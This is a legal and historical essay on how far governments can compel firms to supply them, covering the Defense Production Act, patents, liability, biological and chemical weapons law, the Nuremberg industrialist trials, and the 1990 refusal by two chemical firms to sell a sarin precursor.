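Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. The fine is negligible to a large company, so the pressure to comply comes from the injunction and the risk that its executives will be prosecuted.

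In return, section 707 of the Act protects anyone who obeys an order from liability for damages or penalties for anything that results directly or indirectly from doing so. A commercial customer therefore cannot recover its losses if its goods arrive late because the army's came first. Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas for delivering its jets late during the Vietnam War, and a jury awarded it about $24.5 million. In 1976 a federal appeals court overturned the verdict, holding that informal pressure from officials, as well as formal orders, could excuse the delay.

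Section 707 protects a firm that obeys an order even if a court later finds the order invalid. A firm that disobeys risks prosecution if the order turns out to be valid, so it is rational to comply first and challenge the order later. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, expects in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that a resisting firm would comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days. Rozenshtein credits the point to Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI. A firm can also ask Commerce for an exception on grounds of exceptional hardship, but it must keep complying while Commerce considers the request.

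### Jumping the queue, forced contracts and allocation

The Act contains several separate powers, though people often talk about "invoking" it as if it were one. Suppose a company makes a thousand pumps a month and sells them all to hospitals. A priority rating moves an army order for a hundred pumps to the front of the queue. A compelled contract makes the company accept the army's order even if it has never wanted the army as a customer. Allocation lets the government decide how many of the thousand pumps go to hospitals, soldiers or buyers abroad.

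Officials routinely use the priority power, including for software, and Rozenshtein regards it as well established. The powers to force contracts and to allocate are largely untested. During the Korean War the government rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian buyers, and during the coronavirus pandemic two administrations redirected medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whom Rozenshtein cites, has documented that the government has barely used allocation since the 1950s. Commerce's regulations on allocation let an official make a firm reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived, order it to make or stop making something, or cap the quantity that anyone may use for a given purpose.

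Before using this wider kind of control, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) presents these findings as conditions on Title I generally, but the statute's wording attaches them to controlling the general distribution of a material in the marketplace. An official who wants one firm's product for one agency can probably avoid this requirement by placing a rated order.

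For a firm that refuses on principle, the state's power to force it to accept a contract matters most, because a priority rating on its own only determines which existing customers the firm must serve first.

### Products a firm does not make and terms it will not drop

Some government agencies, including FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security, believe the Act can force a firm to accept a contract for something it does not ordinarily make. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to give that power, and it did not. Rozenshtein adds that courts have become sceptical of officials who find vast authority in ambiguous statutes, an approach called the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court recently used against the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs.

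The regulations partly support Baker, since they let a firm reject an order for "an item not supplied" unless Commerce directs otherwise. The government could read that exception as permission to order anything from anyone, but a regulation cannot give Commerce more power than the statute does, so the scope of the exception still depends on what Congress authorised.

The government's one decent textual argument in reply is that the Act's definition of services includes the development of a critical technology item. An official could describe almost any compelled engineering that way. A court seems unlikely to accept this for a wholly new product from an unwilling firm, but it might for a modest change to an existing one.

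Terms of sale are a harder case. Suppose a firm sells a service to everyone on condition that nobody uses it for surveillance, and the government demands the service without the condition. Rozenshtein, responding to the 2026 threat to use the Act against Anthropic, shows that each side's case depends on how it describes the demand. The government would call it the same product on different terms, and could rely on the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as seem necessary. The firm would answer that the condition is part of the service and that it sells no unrestricted version. It could also cite its right to reject a buyer who will not meet its regular terms. Bullock thinks neither argument is certain to succeed. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government.

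Whether the firm applies its condition to every customer should matter a lot. A use restriction that every customer has to accept is plausibly a regularly established term. A clause written for the army alone looks like the discrimination against rated orders that the regulations forbid. If the firm has ever sold the product to anyone without the clause, it can hardly claim that the unrestricted version does not exist. The type of product matters too. A chemical maker will struggle to show that the government wants a new product, because the chemicals are the same whatever the contract says. A company that keeps running a service for its customer has a better argument, because it would have to go on doing something for the government that it does for nobody else.

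The government's case is weakest when it wants the firm to rebuild the product. The nearest precedents are two disputes between the FBI and Apple over locked iPhones, in 2015 and 2016. Both arose under the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue the orders they need to carry out their other powers. In a drugs case in Brooklyn, Apple could probably have extracted the data from an older phone without writing new software, but a magistrate judge refused to make it help, finding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". In California, another magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a phone that one of the San Bernardino shooters had used. Apple would have had to write a version of its operating system without the protections against guessing the passcode. Apple objected, and the FBI dropped the case in March 2016 after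 it found another way in.

The Apple cases don't settle whether a state can make a firm create software, because no appeals court ruled on the question. Rozenshtein notes that the Defense Production Act would give the government a stronger legal basis than it had against Apple, because the Act expressly allows compulsion. He still thinks courts might balk at forcing a company to build something fundamentally at odds with its product. If the product generates or selects speech, the firm can also object on First Amendment grounds, though the law there is unsettled. An order binds the company, but its engineers can resign rather than carry it out, because the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude.

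Uncertainty on all these points helps the government more than the firm. Rozenshtein argues that the Defense Secretary did not need to win in court, only to make the threat credible enough to change the company's behaviour. Baker observes that holding a power in reserve can give the government enough leverage to get a result through consultation.

### Whether the Act is still in force

Most of the Defense Production Act has an expiry date, and Congress has renewed it more than fifty times, often for short periods. A defence bill of December 2025 moved the date from January 30 to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A stopgap funding law, signed on September 2, then moved it to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026; Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026). At the start of December 2026 the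 powers were therefore in force, but due to lapse within days unless Congress extended them again.

A longer renewal would probably come with changes. The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, which the House Financial Services Committee approved 41–0 in April, would extend the Act to September 30, 2031, and limit the president's use of Title I to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service found no matching Senate bill as of August. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Palmer, 2026) proposed the same five-year extension without new conditions.

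The new conditions would help a refusing firm, since a dispute over contract terms alone would not justify a rated order. But they may be weaker than they look, because presidents have declared national emergencies freely and dozens are in force at any time.

The Defense Production Act has lapsed at least twice in the last forty years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, but they can arguably place rated orders under contracts that already had a rating, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Section 707 never expires, so a firm that obeyed an order while the Act was in force keeps its protection.

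### Seizing the plant

The earlier lapse lasted throughout the Gulf War. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush relied instead on older statutes and delegated powers under them to his departments. One of those statutes, section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act (now 50 USC 3816), has no expiry date and is much harsher than Title I.

The law lets the president, acting through the head of any agency, place an order with anyone who runs a plant, mine or other facility "capable of producing" the articles or materials needed. Congress must have authorised the government to buy these goods exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme. The firm must put the order ahead of all others and fill it on time. If it fails, the president may take immediate possession of the plant and have a government agency run it. Wilful refusal is a felony punishable by up to three years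 in prison and a fine of up to $50,000.

The owner is entitled to "fair and just compensation", either for the goods or as rent for the plant, and can sue for more. It could also argue in court that Congress never authorised the purchase, or that what the government wants is not an article or a material. That last argument might succeed for a software service, since the statute dates from 1948 and its drafters had factories in mind. A factory owner has less room to refuse than under the rated-order rules, because the words "capable of producing" mean that never having sold the item is no defence.

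The Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that a president cannot seize a business without a law of this sort. That April, during the Korean War, President Truman had ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he believed would endanger the troops. The dispute was over wages and prices, not a refusal to sell steel. The companies sued and won, six votes to three. Justice Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither provided it. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize businesses in labour disputes.

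Truman had statutes he might have used. The Defense Production Act then included a power to requisition property, but the government told the courts that its procedures were too slow for the crisis. The justices were not persuaded. Justice Jackson's concurring opinion, which later courts have followed more than Black's, ranks a president's authority as highest when Congress has approved the action and lowest when Congress has opposed it. A refusing firm therefore has reason to ask which statute an official is using and whether the official has followed its steps. The Defense Production Act's requisition power is no longer available because Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

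### Patents, know-how and secrecy orders

A firm cannot rely on a patent to refuse the US government, because 28 USC 1498 allows the United States to use any patented invention, or have a contractor make it, without the owner's permission. The government can do this without an emergency and without negotiating first. The owner cannot get an injunction against the government or the contractor. Its only remedy is to sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation", which is usually a royalty set by the court. Congress extended the protection to contractors in 1918, at the Navy's request, after a court ruling had left shipbuilders open to injunctions over patented equipment.

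The power is useful even when the government doesn't exercise it. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, suggested that the government might buy generic copies of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer roughly halved its price. The patent was the only obstacle in that case, because other companies already knew how to make the pill.

Section 1498 covers only what the patent describes. A patent has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, but a working factory depends on much that the patent leaves out, such as settings that the engineers found by trial and error, cell lines, supplier lists, and unwritten habits. The statute does not entitle the government to any of these or let it make the firm's staff teach a competitor. It does not apply at all to a method that a company keeps as a trade secret and never patents. The statute's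 similar rule for copyright would cover copying a program the government already has, but would not entitle the government to obtain a copy from the firm.

Could the government simply take the secrets? In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the state must pay when it takes them. But payment is only half the problem. An official would still need a statute that authorises the taking, and no general one exists for unwritten know-how. (The Atomic Energy Act has special rules for nuclear inventions.)

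The government can also keep an invention secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defence agency concludes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must withhold the patent and order the inventor not to disclose the invention. An order lasts up to a year, but agencies can renew it for as long as they think necessary. The inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation for damage the order causes and for any government use of the invention. Anyone who discloses the invention can face up to two years in prison.

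A secrecy order doesn't force a firm to sell its invention, though it leaves the government as the only buyer because the firm may not tell other customers about the invention. A firm that objects to military use can still decline to build it, but loses the civilian market it hoped to serve.

### Who pays if the product does harm

Compelled firms can also be sued over what they supply, a risk that a fair price does not cover. In the 1960s the government ordered the herbicide Agent Orange from several chemical companies, under contracts that fixed the formula and carried priority ratings. US forces sprayed it over Vietnam, and veterans who blamed it for their illnesses later sued the manufacturers, who settled in 1984 for $180 million. Two of them, Hercules and Wm. T. Thompson, then asked the government to reimburse their shares of the settlement.

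In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled six to two that the government did not have to reimburse the companies that made the herbicide. The companies argued that by dictating the formula, the government had implicitly guaranteed it. The court held that such a guarantee covers whether a contractor can make a satisfactory product by following the specification, not claims by third parties years later. The companies also argued that by compelling production under the Defense Production Act, the government had implicitly promised to bear the consequences. The court found no such promise and doubted that any official could have made one, because the Anti-Deficiency Act generally forbids agencies to take on open-ended debts that Congress has not funded. Section 707 did not help the companies either, because it can protect a firm from liability but does not require the government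 to repay money the firm has already paid out.

Contractors now have somewhat more legal protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), four years after the settlement, the Supreme Court recognised a defence for military suppliers against claims over a product's design. The supplier must show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the product met them, and that the supplier warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. A firm that sells an off-the-shelf commercial product to the army may fail the first test.

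After *Hercules*, a firm that refuses to sell without an indemnity looks more reasonable, because it may only be asking for protection that the courts will not read into the contract later. The government can agree to an indemnity if Congress has authorised it.

### Britain and the European Union

British law also lets the state use patents, and is more explicit about the purposes. Under sections 55 to 59 of the Patents Act 1977, a government department, or anyone it authorises in writing, may use a patented invention "for the services of the Crown" without the owner's consent. The Act expressly includes supplying other countries for defence, providing certain medicines, and producing or using atomic energy. In 1965 the House of Lords read an earlier version of the law broadly, letting the health ministry supply hospitals with an imported copy of a Pfizer antibiotic.

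The department and the owner are supposed to agree on terms, and a court settles them if they cannot. A British owner can also claim the profit it lost by not getting the supply contract, if it could have filled the contract with its existing capacity. The American statute has no separate provision for this, but an owner can argue for lost profits as part of its compensation. Neither Crown use nor its American counterpart transfers know-how.

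The European Union gives firms more freedom to refuse government orders than the United States does. Its Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which began to apply in May 2026, lets the European Commission send companies priority-rated requests for goods in short supply once the member states have declared an emergency. A company may decline if it explains why. If it accepts, it must put the order ahead of its other commitments and can be fined for failing to deliver.

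The European Union comes closer to compulsion with semiconductors. Under the European Chips Act of 2023, the Commission can impose priority orders during a shortage, but mainly on plants that sought a special status under the Act or agreed to such orders when they took public money. These firms accepted the obligation as part of a deal they could have declined, which avoids the objection that the state imposed it after the fact.

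At the end of 2025 the Union also adopted a regulation on compulsory licences for cross-border crises. If voluntary agreements have failed, the Commission can authorise another manufacturer to use a patent across the Union, in return for payment to the owner. Previously, governments facing an epidemic in several countries depended on separate national licences. These European measures cover civilian crises, and military supply remains largely a national matter. France, for example, has had the power since 2023 to make companies put military orders first.

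## Biological weapons: when the use itself is forbidden

Every power of compulsion described so far assumes that the government may lawfully have what it orders, but it may not lawfully have biological weapons. These weapons use germs or toxins (poisons that living things produce) to make people, animals or crops ill. Almost every state has joined a treaty that forbids possessing them, and American law makes producing one a serious crime. A firm that refuses to help make one doesn't need the arguments from property or conscience, and in a clear case it would break the law by agreeing.

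### How the ban reached private firms

The United States had an offensive biological weapons programme until 1969, with a stockpile meant to deter an enemy from using such weapons first. On 25 November that year, President Nixon renounced lethal biological agents and all other methods of biological warfare, and limited research to defensive measures such as immunisation. He gave as a reason that the weapons might cause global epidemics (*Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969). His decision set government policy but did not forbid companies anything, and a later president could have reversed it.

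On the same day, Henry Kissinger signed the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), a top-secret order putting the decision into effect. It confined the programme to defence but allowed research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents where this was needed to work out a defence. The boundary between defensive and offensive work has been hard to draw ever since.

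The Biological Weapons Convention made the policy an international obligation. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Three of its articles matter to a supplier.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, in the text published by the non-profit NTI, commits each member state "never in any circumstance" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins, unless "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" justify the type and amount (prophylactic means preventing disease). The same ban covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. It has no exception for war or retaliation. Article I does not mention use, which the Geneva Protocol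 of 1925 had already prohibited, but the member states have since agreed that it covers use too, because nobody can use a weapon without possessing it.

Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids a state to transfer the banned items to anyone, or to help any state, group of states or international organisation make or acquire them. Article IV requires each state to prohibit and prevent the banned activities within its territory. Firms are not parties to the Convention, so in practice it applies to them through Article IV and the national laws that implement it.

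Congress passed a criminal law for this purpose only in 1990, fifteen years after the United States ratified the Convention. The *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* has two stated purposes, to implement the Convention and to protect the country against biological terrorism, and it disclaims any intent to restrict peaceful research. Its main provision, now section 175 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, creates two offences.

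The more serious offence carries up to life in prison. It covers anyone who knowingly develops, produces, stockpiles, transfers, acquires, retains or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon", or who knowingly helps a foreign state or any organisation to do so. It also covers attempts, threats and conspiracies to do so. The lesser offence carries up to ten years. It covers knowingly possessing an agent, toxin or delivery system of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify, so prosecutors need not prove that anyone intended to use it as a weapon.

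The statute applies to "whoever" does these things, and in federal law that word normally includes companies as well as individuals. It also covers conduct abroad if an American national commits the offence or is the victim.

The better reading of section 175 is that it covers work done for the US government, by officials and contractors alike, though no court appears to have had to decide the point. The section has no exemption for such work, whereas the ban on possessing smallpox virus, a few provisions later in the same chapter, exempts anyone acting under the health secretary's authority. The best argument for an unwritten exemption is that courts sometimes read general criminal laws as leaving officials free to do their lawful duties, as when a police driver breaks the speed limit in a chase. But no official has a lawful duty to make a weapon that the country has promised never to make,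 and punishing everyone except those working for the state would be a poor way to implement a treaty between states.

Even if the current Justice Department would not prosecute a contractor for filling a Pentagon order, a later administration could, because federal law sets no time limit on prosecuting this offence if the conduct created a foreseeable risk of death. A firm that officials misled about the law would have a defence of reasonable reliance only if it had asked them and had good reason to believe their answer.

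### A rated order for a forbidden weapon

If an agency nevertheless sent a firm a rated order under the Defense Production Act for a biological weapon, the order would almost certainly be invalid, and the firm could raise that as its defence to a charge of wilful refusal. The regulations do not list illegality among the grounds for rejecting a rated order, but the Act does not let the president suspend the criminal law. Courts are also reluctant to find that one statute implicitly overrides another, especially when the one said to be overridden is later and more specific.

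Section 707 of the Act, which protects firms that obey orders under it, complicates this a little, because a lawyer could argue that the "penalties" it covers include criminal ones. But if a firm relied on that argument, its executives could go to prison if a court decided that an order to commit a felony was not an order under the Act. Section 707 would also not protect the firm in a foreign or international court.

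With most rated orders, it is sensible for a firm to comply first and sue afterwards. Here, complying would itself be a crime, so the firm should refuse, give its reasons in writing and ask a court for a ruling before it makes anything.

### What the supplier knew

A government can also ignore or change its own law, and then a firm's domestic courts may be no help. The main precedents come from the trials of German industrialists after the Second World War. None of them involved biological weapons, but they established that a businessman can be guilty of a crime he helps his own government commit.

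The trial of Bruno Tesch is the closest case to a dual-use sale. Zyklon B was a prussic-acid gas with a large legitimate market for killing lice and other vermin, and the SS used it to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. Tesch owned a Hamburg firm, Tesch & Stabenow, that took orders for the gas, and Karl Weinbacher ran it while Tesch travelled. In the National Archives' *Statement at the trial of Bruno Tesch*, Tesch swore that the firm had the sole right to supply Zyklon B east of the river Elbe. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Tesch, Weinbacher and the firm's senior technician, Joachim Drosihn. According to the official report, *The Zyklon B Case*, they were charged with supplying gas used to exterminate Allied nationals in concentration camps, "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used".

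All three denied knowing the gas's purpose. Tesch's counsel also argued that supplying a material with legitimate uses could not be a war crime, even if they had known. The judge advocate, who advised the court on law, did not treat the gas's ordinary use as a defence. He told the court it had to be sure that the gas had killed Allied nationals, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew its purpose.

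The evidence of Tesch's knowledge was fairly direct. A former bookkeeper testified to having read a travel report in which Tesch recorded a proposal to kill Jews with prussic acid and offered to train SS men in the method. There was no such evidence against Weinbacher. The prosecution asked the court to infer that a competent manager, who earned a commission on profits, must have noticed how much gas was going to Auschwitz and understood why. The court convicted both men, and the British hanged them. The court acquitted Drosihn, who had no say over sales. The judge advocate had advised that if Drosihn could neither influence nor prevent the deliveries, he could not be guilty, whatever he knew.

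The defence raised state pressure only after the verdict, when asking for lighter sentences. Tesch's lawyer said that if Tesch had agreed to the use, he did so under enormous pressure from the SS, which would have got its way without him. Weinbacher's lawyer said that the SS would have handed over to the Gestapo anyone who refused. The court sentenced both men to death without giving reasons, so it is unclear whether it disbelieved these claims or thought them irrelevant to a crime of this size.

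American judges considered the same gas two years later and acquitted. US Military Tribunal Nuremberg's *The IG Farben Trial* (1948) dealt with the chemical cartel that had tried to buy Norsk Hydro's heavy water. IG Farben held 42.5% of Degesch, which sold Zyklon B, and three of the defendants sat on Degesch's board. The tribunal was convinced that Degesch had supplied large quantities to the SS for mass murder. But it held that neither the volume nor the destination proved that the directors knew about the killing, because the crowded, filthy camps needed insecticide. Degesch's manager, Gerhard Peters, had learned the truth in the summer of 1943 from an SS man who swore him to secrecy on pain of death. Peters testified that he kept the secret from the board.

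The two verdicts are compatible, since Tesch was much closer to the customer and one of his employees testified against him. Weinbacher's conviction is harder to reconcile with the American verdict, because the British court relied on roughly the kind of inference that the Americans rejected. A supplier therefore cannot be sure how much a court will infer from a suspicious order. A dual-use product's legitimate use protects an honest supplier from such inferences, but it also makes the supplier easier to deceive.

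### What the state forced the supplier to do

In the other trials, the industrialists could hardly deny knowing that they had used forced labour, because the labourers worked in their own factories. They pleaded necessity, arguing that the state had left them no choice.

Friedrich Flick, who controlled a coal and steel group, stood trial with five associates on charges that included using slave labour, plundering plants in occupied countries and supporting the SS. According to the trial record on the Mazal Library website, Flick's counsel argued that no one in the Third Reich could have refused the government's production demands on the grounds that he would not employ foreign workers or concentration camp prisoners. The tribunal largely agreed. It found that the state had fixed the quotas, allocated the workers and was ready to punish obstruction savagely, and it accepted this defence for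 four of the defendants. It rejected the defence for Flick and Bernhard Weiss because Weiss, with Flick's approval, had sought a bigger order for railway wagons than the government required and had then obtained Russian prisoners to fill it.

The Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi War Crimes Trials* says Flick was sentenced to seven years. Weiss received two and a half, and Otto Steinbrinck received five for his part in the SS. The tribunal acquitted the other three. It did not have to decide whether a businessman must accept martyrdom when the state would find another supplier. The prosecutors had called that question academic, because the evidence did not show that Flick would have idled his plants rather than use slaves, even if refusing had been safe.

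The IG Farben tribunal turned this into a general rule. An order excuses a defendant only if it leaves him no moral choice, and it does not excuse someone who helped bring it about, did more than it required or acted on his own initiative. Prosecutors charged the directors with plunder, planning aggressive war, and enslavement and murder, including at the synthetic rubber factory Farben was building beside Auschwitz. The tribunal acquitted them all of planning the war. It accepted the defence of necessity for most of them on forced labour but convicted five, who received between six and eight years. It convicted thirteen of the twenty-three defendants overall, some only of plunder, and the shortest sentence was eighteen months. One of the thirteen, Heinrich Oster, had approved a scheme to expand light-metal production at Norsk Hydro under German occupation, knowing that the company opposed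 it.

Judge Hebert dissented on the necessity defense. He thought Farben had cooperated willingly because it was short of workers, and quoted a defendant who had largely admitted it.

The judges in *The Krupp Trial* took a view much closer to Hebert's. Alfried Krupp and eleven other officials of the arms maker faced charges of aggressive war, conspiracy, plunder and the use of forced labour. The tribunal dismissed the first two charges, convicted six men of plunder, and convicted eleven of the twelve over forced labour. It rejected the defence of necessity for two reasons. First, a threat excuses a crime only if it overpowers the person's will, and the evidence showed that the firm had an "ardent desire" for forced workers. Second, the harm avoided must be in proportion to the harm done, and Krupp probably faced nothing worse than losing his plant, while the others risked losing their jobs.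 The court noted that the army had dismissed a general who refused to deport French workers, a real but bearable penalty.

Krupp was sentenced to twelve years and the loss of his property, and the others to between nearly three and twelve years. In 1951, when Washington wanted West Germany as an ally, the American high commissioner, John McCloy, cut nearly all the sentences to time served and returned Krupp's properties, according to Vanderbilt University's *Krupp Trial*. One of the judges, William Wilkins, later attributed the decision to political expediency. The decision gives executives no legal defense for obeying their government, though they could fairly conclude from the politics that the consequences of obeying are survivable.

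Under the tests in these judgments, a modern American firm could not plead necessity for making a biological weapon. The penalties for refusing a rated order are far too light. Losing government business, or even the company, is the kind of loss the Krupp judges thought insufficient. A director whose government threatens to kill his family might be able to plead necessity.

The duty to refuse also has limits. One of the Krupp judges, in a separate opinion, objected to making every citizen who contributes to a war decide, at the risk of prosecution, whether the war is lawful. A supplier can reasonably leave that question to others, but it must judge for itself a specific act that is plainly criminal and that its own product makes possible.

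George Merck's wartime work shows how much depends on the law at the time. As president of the drug company Merck & Co., he agreed in 1942 to run the War Research Service, the civilian agency that directed early American research on biological warfare. The United States had signed but not ratified the Geneva Protocol, which in any case banned only the use of biological weapons, not research or production. Merck broke no law, and he feared, as many officials did, that Germany or Japan might use such weapons first. One can still think he should have declined, but only as a matter of conscience, to avoid complicity in a lawful programme. If a drug company's president did the same work today to build an offensive stockpile, section 175 would apply.

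### Where defence ends

A government that belongs to the Convention is unlikely to tell a firm that it is ordering a biological weapon. It would call the project biodefence, and that might be true. Testing a vaccine or a detector requires something to test it against, and *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that this is why the ban on agents is not absolute. The Convention has no inspectors who could check a government's description.

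In September 2001, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad reported in The New York Times on three secret American projects. In Clear Vision, the CIA had contractors build and test copies of a Soviet germ bomblet. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small production plant from equipment on the open market to see whether anyone would notice a terrorist group doing the same, and made only harmless substitutes in it. Jefferson was a Defense Intelligence Agency plan to make an altered form of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine still worked. Officials defended all three as protective.

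Jefferson fits the Convention reasonably well, provided that the quantity was no more than the vaccine tests needed. Bacchus produced no banned agent. Clear Vision is much harder to defend, because Article I's exception for "protective or other peaceful purposes" covers agents and toxins but not weapons. Its defenders had to argue that a copy made for study is not "designed" for hostile purposes, and officials pointed out that the copies lacked parts that a working bomb would need. The United States already read the weapons clause narrowly. According to the ICRC, it regarded an item as prohibited only if its design showed that it could have no other use, or if its makers intended it to be capable of the forbidden use. Few items would meet either test, but a bomblet copied for testing comes uncomfortably close to doing so.

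American criminal law is looser here than the treaty. *18 USC 175* defines "for use as a weapon" by purpose, and its exception for protective purposes and "bona fide research" covers delivery systems as well as agents. A contractor on a project like Clear Vision could therefore help its government breach the Convention without committing a crime. The firm's directors might have good reason to turn down such a contract even if its lawyers cleared it.

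The suppliers in these projects differed in how much they knew. A company that sold ordinary equipment for Bacchus had no way of knowing that it was supplying a mock weapons plant, since the exercise was meant to attract no attention. The contractors on Clear Vision knew what they were building, but they could not know what else the CIA was doing, or whether some other project would use their test results to make a weapon. In secret work, each contractor sees only a defensible piece of the whole, and a government that had gone back to making weapons would presumably divide the work in the same way.

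A firm can narrow the gap by asking, before it signs:

- What defensive question will the work answer, and why would a harmless substitute not answer it?
- How does the quantity follow from the planned tests, and who will destroy what is left over?
- Does any part of the work involve a munition or another means of delivery?
- Has a lawyer from outside the agency that wants the work reviewed it against the Convention as well as section 175, and will the agency put the conclusion in writing?
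- Does the government include the project in the annual declarations about biodefence that the Convention's members have agreed to exchange?

Whether the project includes a means of delivery deserves the most weight, because legitimate reasons to hold a small amount of a dangerous agent are much easier to find than legitimate reasons to build something that spreads it. Whether the government has declared the project is weaker evidence, since it may keep a legitimate project secret to hide a gap in its defences.

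Some answers will be classified, but the agency can still brief a company lawyer who has a security clearance. If it refuses even that, the firm can learn something from the refusal, as Norsk Hydro did when IG Farben avoided its question. Asking also matters legally. Section 175 punishes only what a person does knowingly, but American courts consider a person to know a fact if they strongly suspect it and deliberately avoid confirming it.

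If the government's answers leave the firm honestly unsure whether a project is protective, the firm should be free to refuse without penalty. Otherwise the state would be making it risk a life sentence on assurances it cannot check. The government can still do the work in its own laboratories, as it already does with much of its most dangerous research, or give the firm the explanation it asked for. But if companies used this freedom to refuse all biodefence work out of caution, the public would have fewer and worse vaccines. Once a firm is satisfied that a project is protective, it can no longer cite the Convention and needs another reason to refuse.

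## A lawful but objectionable use: the nerve-gas ingredient of 1990

In 1990 American law allowed the government to make nerve gas. No treaty like the Biological Weapons Convention covered chemical weapons, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only their use. The United States also kept the right to retaliate in kind against a gas attack, and President George H. W. Bush did not offer to give up that right until May 1991, according to the General Accounting Office's *Arms Control* (1991). So when two chemical companies refused to sell the Army an ingredient of sarin, a lethal nerve agent, they had no legal ban to cite and relied on company policy.

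### The shell and its missing ingredient

The Army wanted the sarin for the M687, a shell for its standard howitzer. According to GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1990), one canister inside the shell held a chemical called DF and another held a mixture based on isopropyl alcohol. Firing the gun ruptured the thin discs between the canisters, and the two chemicals reacted in flight to form sarin. The Army stored the DF canisters away from the shells so that an accident or theft would not yield a finished weapon. The Pentagon wanted these "binary" weapons partly because it feared its older ones would leak.

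Making DF required thionyl chloride, a common industrial chemical used in pesticides and plastics. The Army had been using a supply left over from the 1950s. When that supply ran out in January 1990, production at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas stopped. To stay on schedule, the Army needed 160,000 pounds (about 73 tonnes) by June.

Only two American companies made thionyl chloride on that scale: Occidental Chemical, which belonged to Occidental Petroleum, and Mobay, the Pittsburgh subsidiary of the West German company Bayer. Both refused to sell, saying company policy forbade sales that would contribute to chemical weapons. Mobay had already rejected Army purchase orders in 1989, according to Multinational Monitor's *Curbing Kerr-McGee*, a news round-up from April 1990.

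The industry had been reluctant for years. According to HuffPost UK's *What Happened to the US Army's Chemical Weapons?*, which summarises a study by the political scientist Karen Winzoski, the Army invited bids in December 1981 to make the chemicals for sarin and also asked large firms about an ingredient of VX, another nerve agent. All the large companies it contacted refused. The Pentagon then obtained money to make the precursors itself at Pine Bluff, but the arsenal still had to buy its raw materials from private suppliers.

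### A threat rather than an order

On 27 March 1990 the Pentagon confirmed that it was considering forcing the two companies to sell. The means would have been a rated order under the Defense Production Act, but the Commerce Department had not yet directed the companies to do anything, according to *Pentagon May Force Gas Sales* (1990), an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times. Nearly four weeks later, Newsweek's *A Chemical Reaction* (1990) described the Pentagon as still considering compulsion.

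Multinational Monitor is the exception, since it reported that Commerce "has demanded" the sale under the Act. Its item is less reliable than the others. It opens by saying that the government "may" take legal action, and it mistakes the 160,000 pounds of thionyl chloride for 160,000 pounds of sarin. Winzoski, too, concluded that the Pentagon never invoked the Act. The government almost certainly threatened an order and never issued one. (Pentagon purchase orders often carry a priority rating as a matter of routine, so the firms may technically have refused rated orders already, but none of the reports mentions a rating, and officials spoke as though they had yet to use the Act.)

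Winzoski argues that the government did not force the sale because the Pentagon expected the companies to use a court fight to remind the public that the Army, not the industry, was responsible for chemical weapons. A legal defeat was less likely. The government probably had the power to get its thionyl chloride, because both firms already sold the chemical commercially and Commerce could have directed them to accept an order despite their policies.

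### The June deadline and the June accord

Newsweek reported that the deadline was 2 June and that the Pentagon risked losing $47 million for its chemical weapons programme by missing it. But according to GAO, the law that provided the money required the Army to certify, before spending it, that its canister supplier, the Marquardt Company, was delivering fast enough to clear a backlog by 1 October, and that the new production lines at Pine Bluff had passed their tests. The June date was probably the latest the Army could receive the chemical and still keep to that timetable.

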